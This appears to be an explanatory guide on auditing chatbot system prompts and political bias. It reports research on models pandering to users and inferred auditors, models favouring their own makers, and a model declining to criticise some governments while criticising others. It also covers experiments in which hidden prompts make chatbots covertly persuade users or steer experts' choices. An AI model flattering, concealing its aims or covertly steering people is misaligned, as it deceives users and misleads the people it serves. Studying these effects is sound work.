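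6. Log each difference with the date, surface, plan, relevant rule and both rates. Ask the provider for an explanation and record the reply.

A mismatch doesn't show that the provider published a false prompt, because the app may use different settings or add harmless formatting instructions. A match is also limited evidence, since a hidden instruction about one politician won't show up unless somebody asks about that politician.

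| What the test finds | Possible explanations | What an inside auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| The live product refuses more often | A filter, an unpublished block or a different model setting | The full text and filter decisions for real conversations |
| The live product cites different sources from those in a test with search on | Another search supplier or a list of favoured sites | The ranking rules and any lists of preferred or blocked sites |
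| Subscription plans give different answers | Separate prompts or separate models | The rules that assign users to each version |
| Everything matches | A complete prompt, or questions that missed the hidden part | The running system's text, compared with the public file |

Only an independent auditor with inside access can confirm that the published text is complete. The auditor would draw a random sample of recent conversations, with personal details removed, and read everything the model received before it answered. From the company's records, the auditor could also learn things that questioning from outside can't establish: who approved each instruction, how many users got each version, and whether staff moved a deleted rule into the model's training.

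A provider could make later audits easier by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each complete prompt, a short code that changes if a single character does. Months later, an auditor could use the fingerprint to confirm that the prompt on file is the one the provider registered. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the text. The provider would have to fingerprint a template that leaves out the parts that vary between users, such as the date and stored memories. The auditor should also choose which dates to inspect, because a provider that knows them in advance can clean up its prompts beforehand.

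## Measuring political slant and reporting the results

Even a complete and audited system prompt doesn't show which way a chatbot's answers lean. Evaluators have to collect answers and score them, and the scores depend on what they count as neutral. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

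### What a neutral answer would be

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Jonathan Stray (2025) proposes "maximum equal approval", a definition of neutrality that evaluators can test with a survey. On a controversial question, a chatbot should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side approve of, provided that the same percentage of each side approves. Respondents approve of an answer if they think it fairly represents their view among others, even if they don't like it. Stray describes this as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's policy on neutral articles.

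Suppose four answers about rent control get these invented approval rates:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A. Argues that rent control protects tenants | 85% | 25% |
| B. Says only that the issue is complicated | 40% | 40% |
| C. Gives two arguments for each side | 60% | 60% |
| D. Adds evidence on evictions and housing supply to C | 64% | 70% |

Under the strict definition, C wins because it has the highest approval among the answers with equal rates. But both sides approve of D more than C. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, and by that wording D wins, since at least 64% of each side approve of it. The second wording seems better. It's also more practical, because in a survey of 400 people per side, a gap of six points could easily be due to chance.

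Stray rejects two simpler standards. A chatbot that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts might persuade somebody. "Objectivity" is insufficient because a writer can mislead people using only true facts by choosing which ones to include.

Stray's own standard leaves the choice of sides to evaluators. In the rent control debate, the sides could be current tenants, landlords and people who would like to move to the city. He thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit. Each group counts equally whatever its size, whereas OpenAI's rule allots space proportionally. On the most divisive questions, even the best answer might satisfy only 20% of each side, because partisans tend to see balanced coverage as hostile.

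Both sides could also approve of an answer that is wrong. Stray expects people who value accuracy to reject such an answer, but most survey respondents can't check a claim about housing supply. Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems* scores a model's viewpoint preference separately from its truth-seeking, or epistemic integrity. A model might favour rent control and still report the evidence accurately, or favour neither side and get the evidence wrong. Forecasts are one way to separate the two. If a model gives a 70% chance that construction will fall in each of ten cities that adopt rent control, and it falls in about seven, the model's forecasts are sound whatever policy it prefers. If its forecasts are regularly too optimistic about one party's policies, its preference is probably distorting its judgment.

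*Polistemics* (2026) provides some evidence that accuracy is the bigger problem. It tested how models relay parties' positions in two countries when the evidence they receive is missing, vague or contradictory. The models did well on neutrality, with only limited differences between parties. Most failures were in staying faithful to the evidence and handling uncertainty. Given vague or contradictory evidence, models often answered confidently without mentioning the problem. Many of those answers were still correct, probably because the models had learned the parties' positions in training, but a user couldn't have told which ones were correct.

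### Quizzes and political language

Political quizzes like the ones Brookings used are easy to run and repeat. They record a model's forced choices, but a model that picks one side's options may still explain both sides well in an ordinary answer. An average score can also mislead, because a model that is far to the left on guns and far to the right on taxes may score the same as a model that is moderate on both.

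The questionnaire itself may influence the measured slant. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) link two findings that researchers had treated separately: models lean left on standard questionnaires, and they adapt their answers to whoever they infer is asking. If a model infers from the format that a liberal academic is testing it, some of the measured slant is sycophancy toward the auditor. A conservative user who asks the same question in ordinary conversation might get a different answer.

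In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), David Rozado combined four measures into one index, arguing that any single method has its own bias. One of the four compares a model's wording with that of Republican and Democratic legislators, much as Gentzkow and Shapiro did for newspapers. This comparison can detect a slant in vocabulary that a quiz would miss, such as the use of "death tax" instead of "estate tax". It can also count a model as partisan for using a term that one party shares with most economists. An index reduces the effect of any one method's flaws, but it hides disagreement between the methods unless the evaluator also publishes the separate scores.

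### Paired prompts from opposite sides

Anthropic's November 2025 test checked whether a model treats opposing political requests alike. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. Each pair consisted of requests for help on the same topic from two political perspectives, for example an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one defending Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness.

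| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

The last column matters because Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably change the score, and it had recently added instructions on even-handedness to Claude's. GPT-5 scored 89% without a system prompt, so ChatGPT, which has one, might have done better or worse. Anthropic used other companies' prompts where they were public, but OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's, which made the comparison less fair to ChatGPT.

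Anthropic also measured refusals and caveats. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, while Grok 4 almost never did. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Acknowledging them more often isn't always better, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side's case in it.

Paired prompts work well for exposing unequal help, but a chatbot can treat both sides equally and still answer both badly, for example by evading both questions or by filling both persuasive essays with invented statistics. A matching pair of essays also doesn't show what the chatbot tells someone who asks about rent control without taking a side. The test covers mainly American politics, gives every topic the same weight and stops after one reply.

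A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had described a test with about 500 questions. Each of 100 topics has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
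- covering one side when several deserve attention
- refusing without a valid reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral and slightly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged questions produced a moderate amount. Strongly charged liberal questions produced more bias than strongly charged conservative ones. This asymmetry is more informative than the overall score, which doesn't show the direction of bias. A model that flattered both sides equally would score badly without leaning either way. Even OpenAI's reference answers didn't score zero, so a reader needs their score as a baseline to know how much of GPT-4o's 0.107 was avoidable.

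OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes, computer code and other non-political answers. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones. The estimate depends on the same grader and rubric as the main test. OpenAI left web search out of that test, so the results don't cover how ChatGPT chooses sources.

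### Grader models and human judges

A grader model makes it possible to score thousands of answers, but its standard of fairness affects every result. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. Much of the 92% agreement could occur by chance, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would still agree on 82% of them. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

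The graders' disagreements are more useful. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check with 250 prompts, in which Claude and GPT-5 differed most when grading Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives, while Claude failed such pairs. Stray's survey would probably support Claude's grading, because an answer like B in the rent control example represents nobody's view well. A provider whose model tends to give evasive answers would still prefer GPT-5 as the grader.

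Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had users of both parties rate chatbots' political answers, which avoids leaving the definition of fairness to a model. Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall teaches, reports that users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. Hall suggests that companies could use such ratings to adjust their models, and that regulators could use the ratings to begin evaluating bias.

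Ratings measure whether a chatbot's users feel fairly treated, which neither a quiz nor a grader can do, but they don't show whether those users are right. An accurate summary of research that supports one party may look slanted to the other, and a company that trained its model to reduce perceived slant could end up softening true statements. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes the OpenAI and Anthropic tests as "purporting to show" that their models aren't biased. His scepticism is fair to the extent that neither company asked the public.

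### One test, five different results

In June 2026 The Washington Post asked chatbots short political questions and counted how many answers gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. GPT-5.5, the main model in free ChatGPT, gave only the left-leaning argument 80% of the time. Gemini tended to offer both perspectives, according to Noor Hindi's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026).

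*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the experiment on two models and changes one condition at a time. The Post had told the models to write at most 30 words at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person, and not give "the essay" a title. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
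|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the Post's prompt | Similar | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit clearly affects the answers, since 30 words barely leave room for two arguments. The instruction about the title also seemed to matter, perhaps because the word "essay" primes a model to argue for one side, although that difference was within the margin of error. None of the instructions mentions politics. The Post's figures measure which argument a model gives when it has room for only one, so they don't describe an ordinary answer in ChatGPT.

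One of the fringe questions asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. The Post counted yes as the right-leaning answer, though most Republicans would say no. The replication kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule is sensible, but it is a judgement call, and it more than halved GPT-5.5's figure.

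The scoring rule matters just as much. When two grader models looked for any preference for the left, including in answers that covered both sides, they found one in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. Counting only one-sided answers gave 15.8% for GPT-5.5 on the same questions under the same conditions. Most of the tilt was mild, and the graders put only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's answers solidly on the left. Reporting only the lowest or highest figure would mislead readers about ChatGPT.

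Arya, Gab's conservative chatbot, is a starker case. It was the most conservative model in Brookings' quizzes, yet The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that in the Post's test it gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests. Arya's instructions may also have changed its stated opinions more than its writing habits, so that it picked conservative options in a quiz but wrote liberal arguments when asked an open question.

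### Citations and factual accuracy

Counting the sources a chatbot cites is a way to measure the search layer, which OpenAI left out of its test. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Every day the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's reporting by six regional BBC services. They put all 2,100 questions to every chatbot and examined every web address in the 12,600 answers.

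Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, the two Gemini models in 4.1% and 6.9%, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. The researchers think the BBC's restrictions on automated copying are a more likely explanation for most of the difference than distrust of the BBC by Anthropic, because chatbots from companies that respect the restrictions will rarely cite it. Citation counts therefore show whose reporting reaches users, but not why. A chatbot can also cite a balanced list of outlets but summarise them unfairly.

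English Wikipedia was the most cited source overall, even though five of the six services publish in other languages. This affected accuracy, which averaged between 88.9% and 91.3% in five regions but 79.3% on questions from BBC Hindi. When the search failed to find the Hindi article, the models often answered from an English page on a similar subject. One model gave India's share of merchant sailors as 10%, a worldwide industry estimate, but the figure in the BBC Hindi article was 7%.

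The chatbots differed far more on questions with a false premise, which the researchers created by altering a detail in some of the American questions, such as who had said something. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had similar scores before the change, but their accuracy fell to 70% and 19% respectively. Gemini 3 Pro detected 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Users asking about politics often start from a disputed premise, so a test that contains only well-formed questions will overstate how well chatbots serve them.

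A score that combines several kinds of fault can make a product look much worse than a score for one kind. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions, and that 90% of the answers about elections failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and source selection. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, a rate that is also high but much easier to interpret. OpenAI's "less than 0.01%" and Forum AI's 90% differ so much partly because OpenAI counted political bias among all responses, while Forum AI counted several kinds of fault among election answers only.

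### Memory and longer conversations

Most tests use a developer interface or a new account, which leaves out the information the product has stored about the user. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a Princeton study that used real accounts shortly before the 2026 midterm elections. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same kinds of election questions through each participant's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants also described their politics to the researchers, who didn't pass this on to ChatGPT.

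The researchers asked each question twice per memory setting and used the difference between the two answers without memory as a baseline for chance variation. Two grader models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated each answer's slant from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), with the memory setting hidden.

Turning memory on increased the difference in slant by 0.12 standard deviations over the baseline, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This is equivalent to moving one answer in ten by a full point. Answers also shifted towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone, and the slant came from what the answers emphasised.

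These results are preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. The effect is small, and a test with a blank account can't detect it. Even an average over real accounts would partly hide it, because slants towards each user's own side would partly cancel out. The comparison may understate personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off. The 160 volunteers, who agreed to install a browser extension, may also not be typical users.

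Conversations give a chatbot more to adapt to. *AI Pandering* used AI models to play users with various political personas, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety over several turns without declaring an ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations. The news sources they recommended and the confidence they expressed in identical facts also varied by persona. The effect was strongest for extreme personas.

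This figure isn't directly comparable with Princeton's effect, though it looks far larger. A share of conversations doesn't show how far the chatbot moved in each one, and a simulated extremist reveals their views more strongly than most people's chat history does. The result is also compatible with Burn-Murdoch's finding that chatbots draw people with extreme views towards the middle, since both the user and the chatbot can move. For an evaluator, the most worrying part is the difference in confidence. A chatbot may reasonably emphasise different things for a landlord and a tenant, but the likely effect of rent control on construction doesn't depend on who is asking.

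### Restrictive governments and the chatbot's own maker

Left-right tests miss other kinds of political favouritism. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body set up by Meta, published a study of how ten commercial models respond when asked to criticise governments. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the board used seven questions, including requests for critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest. Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles but declined to write them against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

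The requests came from a user in Australia, where all of this is legal. Overall, the models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in countries such as Chile, Japan and the United States than in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey, where the law restricts such criticism. The study works like a paired-prompt test with countries in place of parties. It can't show the cause, and the board didn't claim to know it. The models may have absorbed a bias from their training data, or the companies may have weighed their legal risks. Because the study used only seven questions, the result may also depend a good deal on their wording.

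A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. ABC News describes a separate study, published in Nature in May, in which ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but answered in Chinese that this depends on the definition. An evaluator who tests only in English would miss this difference.

Every provider also has an interest in how its chatbot describes the company. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models favour their own makers. They registered their plan in advance, which stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. They used 25 prompt templates to ask 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, then scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story.

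A raw comparison would be unfair, because some companies have worse scandals and some models are more favorable to every company. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how to correct for both. On a scale from 0 to 1, suppose a model scores 0.55 on stories about its own maker and 0.45 on stories about other companies, a gap of 0.10. Other companies' models score 0.40 and 0.45 on the same two groups, a gap of −0.05. The model's partiality is the difference between the two gaps, 0.10 − (−0.05) = 0.15.

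xAI's models had an estimated partiality of 0.15, on a scale where 1 would mean complete favour for the maker and complete hostility to everyone else. Finke and Casper also found strong evidence of partiality (p < 0.00001) for DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI. They found none for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The result for Alibaba is the least conclusive, since the automatic search had turned up only two suitable stories about it and the researchers added ten by hand.

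The paper's statistical result is better evidence than its examples. The researchers chose the most favourable answers they had, from templates that demanded a single position, which most of the templates didn't. In one example, Grok 4.3 advised a user to change nothing after reading that Grok had consulted Musk's posts, and praised xAI's "transparency and speed of response". The statistical result is especially awkward for Anthropic, because its constitution rules out privileging the company's interests in this way. The cause of the result could be deliberate training, a side effect of training, or something the models developed without anyone intending it.

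Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's political test would have found this bias, because a model can be even-handed between Democrats and Republicans and still defend its maker. An evaluator can check one product on a small scale by asking it to comment on ten bad news stories about its maker and ten similarly serious ones about rivals, then asking a competitor's chatbot to comment on the same twenty.

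### How precise a score is

If a model treats both sides fairly in 90% of the n items in a test, and the items are independent, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n). The margin is 1.6 percentage points with 1,350 items and 4.8 with 150.

Items that share a topic aren't independent. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, or nine per topic, and a model that treats one side of the abortion debate badly in an essay may well do the same in a story. If ρ is the correlation between items on the same topic, the effective sample size is 1,350 divided by 1 + (9 − 1)ρ.

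| Correlation within a topic | Equivalent number of independent pairs | Margin at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,350 | 1.6 points |
| 0.1 | 750 | 2.1 points |
| 0.25 | 450 | 2.8 points |
| 1 | 150 | 4.8 points |

Anthropic was therefore right to treat Gemini's 97% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 94% as similar. The five-point gap between Sonnet and GPT-5 is probably more than chance if the correlation is modest, while Llama 4 is clearly behind under any assumption. (Comparing the models item by item would be more precise, because they all answered the same prompts.)

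The Post's published percentages look like fractions of 30, which suggests about 30 answers per model. If so, Claude's 43.3% has a margin of error of about 18 points. Repeating each question reduces the effect of chance variation in the answers but adds no new topics. Claude's perfect result in the replication came from 95 answers. If these were independent, the true rate of left-only answers could still be as high as about 3%. If they came from 19 questions asked five times each, and Claude always treated a question the same way, the rate could be as high as about 15%.

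None of these margins accounts for a poor choice of questions or a biased grader. Those errors don't shrink as the test gets bigger, and in the replication they changed the result by far more than chance could have.

### What a usable report contains

The report should give a buyer, journalist or regulator enough detail to repeat the test and see where the product did badly. Most disagreements between providers and outsiders come from details that a headline figure leaves out.

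| Item | What the report should give | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The full set, how the evaluators chose it and what they dropped | Dropping fringe questions cut GPT-5.5's left-only share from 34.0% to 15.8% |
| Scoring rule | The full text, with scored examples | "One-sided" and "slightly tilted" produce very different figures |
| Grader | The exact model, and its agreement with rival models and with people of both parties | A grader may pass evasive answers |
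| Surface | The app or developer interface, subscription plan, and memory and search settings | A blank account can't reveal personalisation |
| System prompt | The full text used for each model, or a statement that there was none | One company's finished product competes with another's bare model |
| Date | The days of testing and the model versions | The provider may have changed the product since |
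| Repeats | The number of answers per question and how the evaluators combined them | Chance variation looks like slant |
| Uncertainty | A margin that allows for shared topics | Readers rank models that are effectively tied |
| Poor results | The worst topics, languages and conditions | A good average hides a result like Hindi's |

Anthropic's 2025 report meets more of these requirements than OpenAI's. Anthropic released its questions and grader instructions, reported that two competitors scored higher than Claude, and logged a correction when it found that Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views 35% of the time, not 28%. OpenAI published only sample questions and a simplified version of its grader's instructions, which isn't enough for an outsider to repeat the test. It did disclose where its models failed, including that charged liberal prompts swayed them more than charged conservative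 ones.

Reports also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which the company updated two weeks before the midterms, gives no new scores and refers readers to the previous autumn's evaluation. Voters using ChatGPT that month were using a different model from the ones OpenAI had scored. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, still has a section on political even-handedness, and each section states which configuration of the model the company tested.

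Once the questions are published, a provider can train on them. OpenAI designed its evaluation for training as well as testing, so a better score may partly reflect practice on similar questions. An outside evaluator could keep a second set of questions private until after the test, then release it and write a new one for the next round. Providers could also follow Finke and Casper and register the questions, scoring rule and planned comparisons before testing a new model, with a commitment to publish the results whatever they are.

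## Judging whether disclosure earns users' trust

Providers that publish their prompts and test results presumably hope that people will trust them more for it. Whether people do is a separate question from whether they should. Users feel trust, or show it by relying on an answer. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, use a common definition of trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because you expect the other party to behave well. A chatbot is trustworthy if the people who rely on it are right to do so. Good disclosure can lower trust by revealing problems.

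Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about housing, 80 of them correctly, and users accept 95% of both the correct and the incorrect answers. The provider then discloses that its search tool draws heavily on landlords' publications. The table shows two ways users might react, with invented numbers.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
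| Before the disclosure | 76 | 19 | 95 |
| After it, if users become more selective | 74 | 8 | 82 |
| After it, if users become warier of everything | 66 | 16 | 82 |

A survey would probably record the same loss of trust among the selective users and the wary ones. But the selective users avoid 11 errors and lose 2 good answers, while the wary users avoid 3 errors and lose 10 good answers. Disclosure has worked if it widens the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, whether they accept more or fewer answers overall.

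Trust can also rise when it shouldn't. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was allowed to lie and argued either for or against the theory. Participants whose chatbot promoted the theory rated it as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than those whose chatbot debunked it. A provider that chose between the two chatbots by asking users which they trusted would have picked the one that promoted conspiracy theories.

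### What people say they want to see

After classifying the contents of 1,309 system prompts, Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people about system prompts for a paper at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. They first explained what a system prompt is, using their seven topics and real examples from Anthropic and xAI. Participants divided 100 points among ten possible benefits of system prompts and another 100 among ten possible risks. For three randomly assigned topics, they then chose up to five values that should guide the instructions, from a list of thirteen that included privacy, accountability and freedom from bias. The researchers asked about transparency and control near the end.

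Some form of transparency appealed to 89% of participants. They particularly valued privacy and freedom from bias. The kind of control they considered meaningful depended on which part of the chatbot's behaviour an instruction governed. For example, a user might want to rewrite the instructions on tone but be content to read the ones on safety.

With 109 people, the margin of error on the 89% is about six points, so a bigger sample of similar people would probably still show a large majority. The results for particular topics are less precise. If each participant saw three of the seven topics, about 47 people judged each one, and the margin on a result near 50% is about 14 points.

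The main problem, more than sample size, is that the respondents had just learned that hidden instructions exist and had spent some time weighing the risks. Saying yes to transparency at that point required nothing of them, and "some transparency" could mean anything from a one-line notice to the full text. The survey is decent evidence that people object to secrecy once they know about it, but it doesn't measure how many would open a page of prompts, or trust the chatbot more after reading it. Anthropic could answer the first question by reporting how many of its users have ever visited its page of prompts.

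### A disclosure that people could hardly miss

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) measured what people do after they see part of a prompt. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults each gave their opinion of a policy, chatted with a chatbot that argued for it, and gave their opinion again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Its prompt told it to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants knew only that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

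The researchers split participants at random into three groups of about 500. One group saw a plain chat window. Another first saw a card with the EU's label for AI-generated content, which explained that they would be talking to an AI, and a banner repeated this during the chat. The third group's card had the same label plus a highlighted warning, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", followed by the position the chatbot would argue for. The card also disclosed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide this aim, and quoted the first part of the prompt word for word. Nobody could click past a card for ten seconds. All three groups used the same chatbot, and the server running it had no information about which group a participant was in.

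| Measure | No disclosure | AI label | AI label, aim and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Knew they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Wrote an explicit phrase of disagreement | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Felt deceived, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |

The AI label made no measurable difference to persuasion, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but they already knew the information it gave. Even in the group without a label, 29.5% remembered seeing one.

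Revealing the aim and instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. Participants shown the aim and instructions also rated the chatbot five points colder on a 100-point scale, found the conversation more manipulative, and reported arguing against it more in their heads. They judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, each by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. But they were not significantly angrier and didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group that saw no disclosure.

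The warning may have worked partly because people don't normally bother to argue with a chatbot. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people regarded an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in contesting it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's warning may have restored the habit of arguing back, but they measured counterarguing after the change in opinion, so they can't establish that one caused the other.

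It's harder to say whether the smaller shift left participants better informed. They rated a policy, not the chatbot's individual claims, so we can't tell from the results whether they became selective or just wary. Some scepticism was probably justified. In the earlier British experiments that supplied the prompt, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it used this method, compared with 78% under other prompts. The median conversation in the new experiment contained seven factual claims, which is more than most people would check. The 6.3-point shift that remained isn't necessarily a failure of disclosure, because someone who knows that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may still learn a good argument from it.

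### Why a published prompt is different from a warning card

A system prompt on a web page differs from this card in several ways, most of which suggest that it would affect users less.

The card appeared immediately before the conversation, and participants had to wait in front of it. Even so, about a fifth of them couldn't correctly recall what it said afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among people who did recall it. If 1% of a chatbot's users read its published prompt and reacted just as strongly, the average effect across all users would be less than a tenth of a point.

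The card also stated the prompt's purpose in one sentence, so readers didn't have to interpret the prompt themselves. A commercial chatbot's prompt can run to thousands of words, many of them about tools and formatting, and a reader has to work out which lines matter. An instruction about which kinds of sources count as reliable, for example, might tilt answers about rent control without mentioning the topic.

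The two disclosures differ most in what they reveal. Participants learned that a campaign had told its chatbot to change their minds and hide that it was doing so. No group saw an innocent prompt, such as one asking for accurate and balanced information, so the experiment can't show whether participants disliked seeing any instructions or only these particular ones. The second seems much more likely, and if so, a provider with a fair prompt has little to fear from publishing it. Providers with manipulative prompts are also the least likely to publish them voluntarily.

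Other research supports the idea that content matters. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model used evidence to argue people out of conspiracy beliefs, and one version told participants that the AI would try to persuade them. Belief still fell by 9.1 points in that version. The warning reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the data make a halving of the effect, like the one in the British experiment, very unlikely. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a general warning before the conversation gives some protection.

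The warnings, subjects and participants all differed, so these results don't point to a single cause. The instruction to conceal plausibly contributed to the British card's effect, though this would need a direct test. When an attempt to persuade is open, people can still judge the evidence on its merits, but concealment gives them reason to suspect that the evidence is selective. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so they can't tell how much each contributed.

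Their outcome measures also don't show whether disclosure would keep users over time, which a provider would most want to know. Participants judged an unfamiliar campaign only once, right after a short chat. They couldn't switch to a rival chatbot, and they didn't see the same notice fifty times, by which point many people would have stopped reading it.

The experiment is more directly relevant to chatbots that developers build with an agenda. If a landlords' housing chatbot always argued against rent control, a notice disclosing this above the chat window would probably make users more careful. The label that EU law now requires, which identifies the chatbot as an AI, probably would not have that effect.

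### When people follow a lean they don't know about

How much users gain from disclosure also depends on how much hidden instructions influence them, and the results of two experiments from late 2026 seem to conflict on this point.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst worked with Claude Code for about an hour and faced four choices of method, each with two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and a hidden system prompt told it to make the best honest case for that option. Their summary of the study, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), describes the usual assumption that experts who delegate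 work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The coin flip therefore changed the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points. When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The German site KIberblick adds in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent contradicted them.

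The agent was also randomly assigned a lean on the final recommendation, either to expand the programme or to end it. This lean had an effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. However, the leans on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and the sample was small, but it makes sense that influencing each step of an analysis can influence its conclusion.

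In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some participants, the chatbot covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

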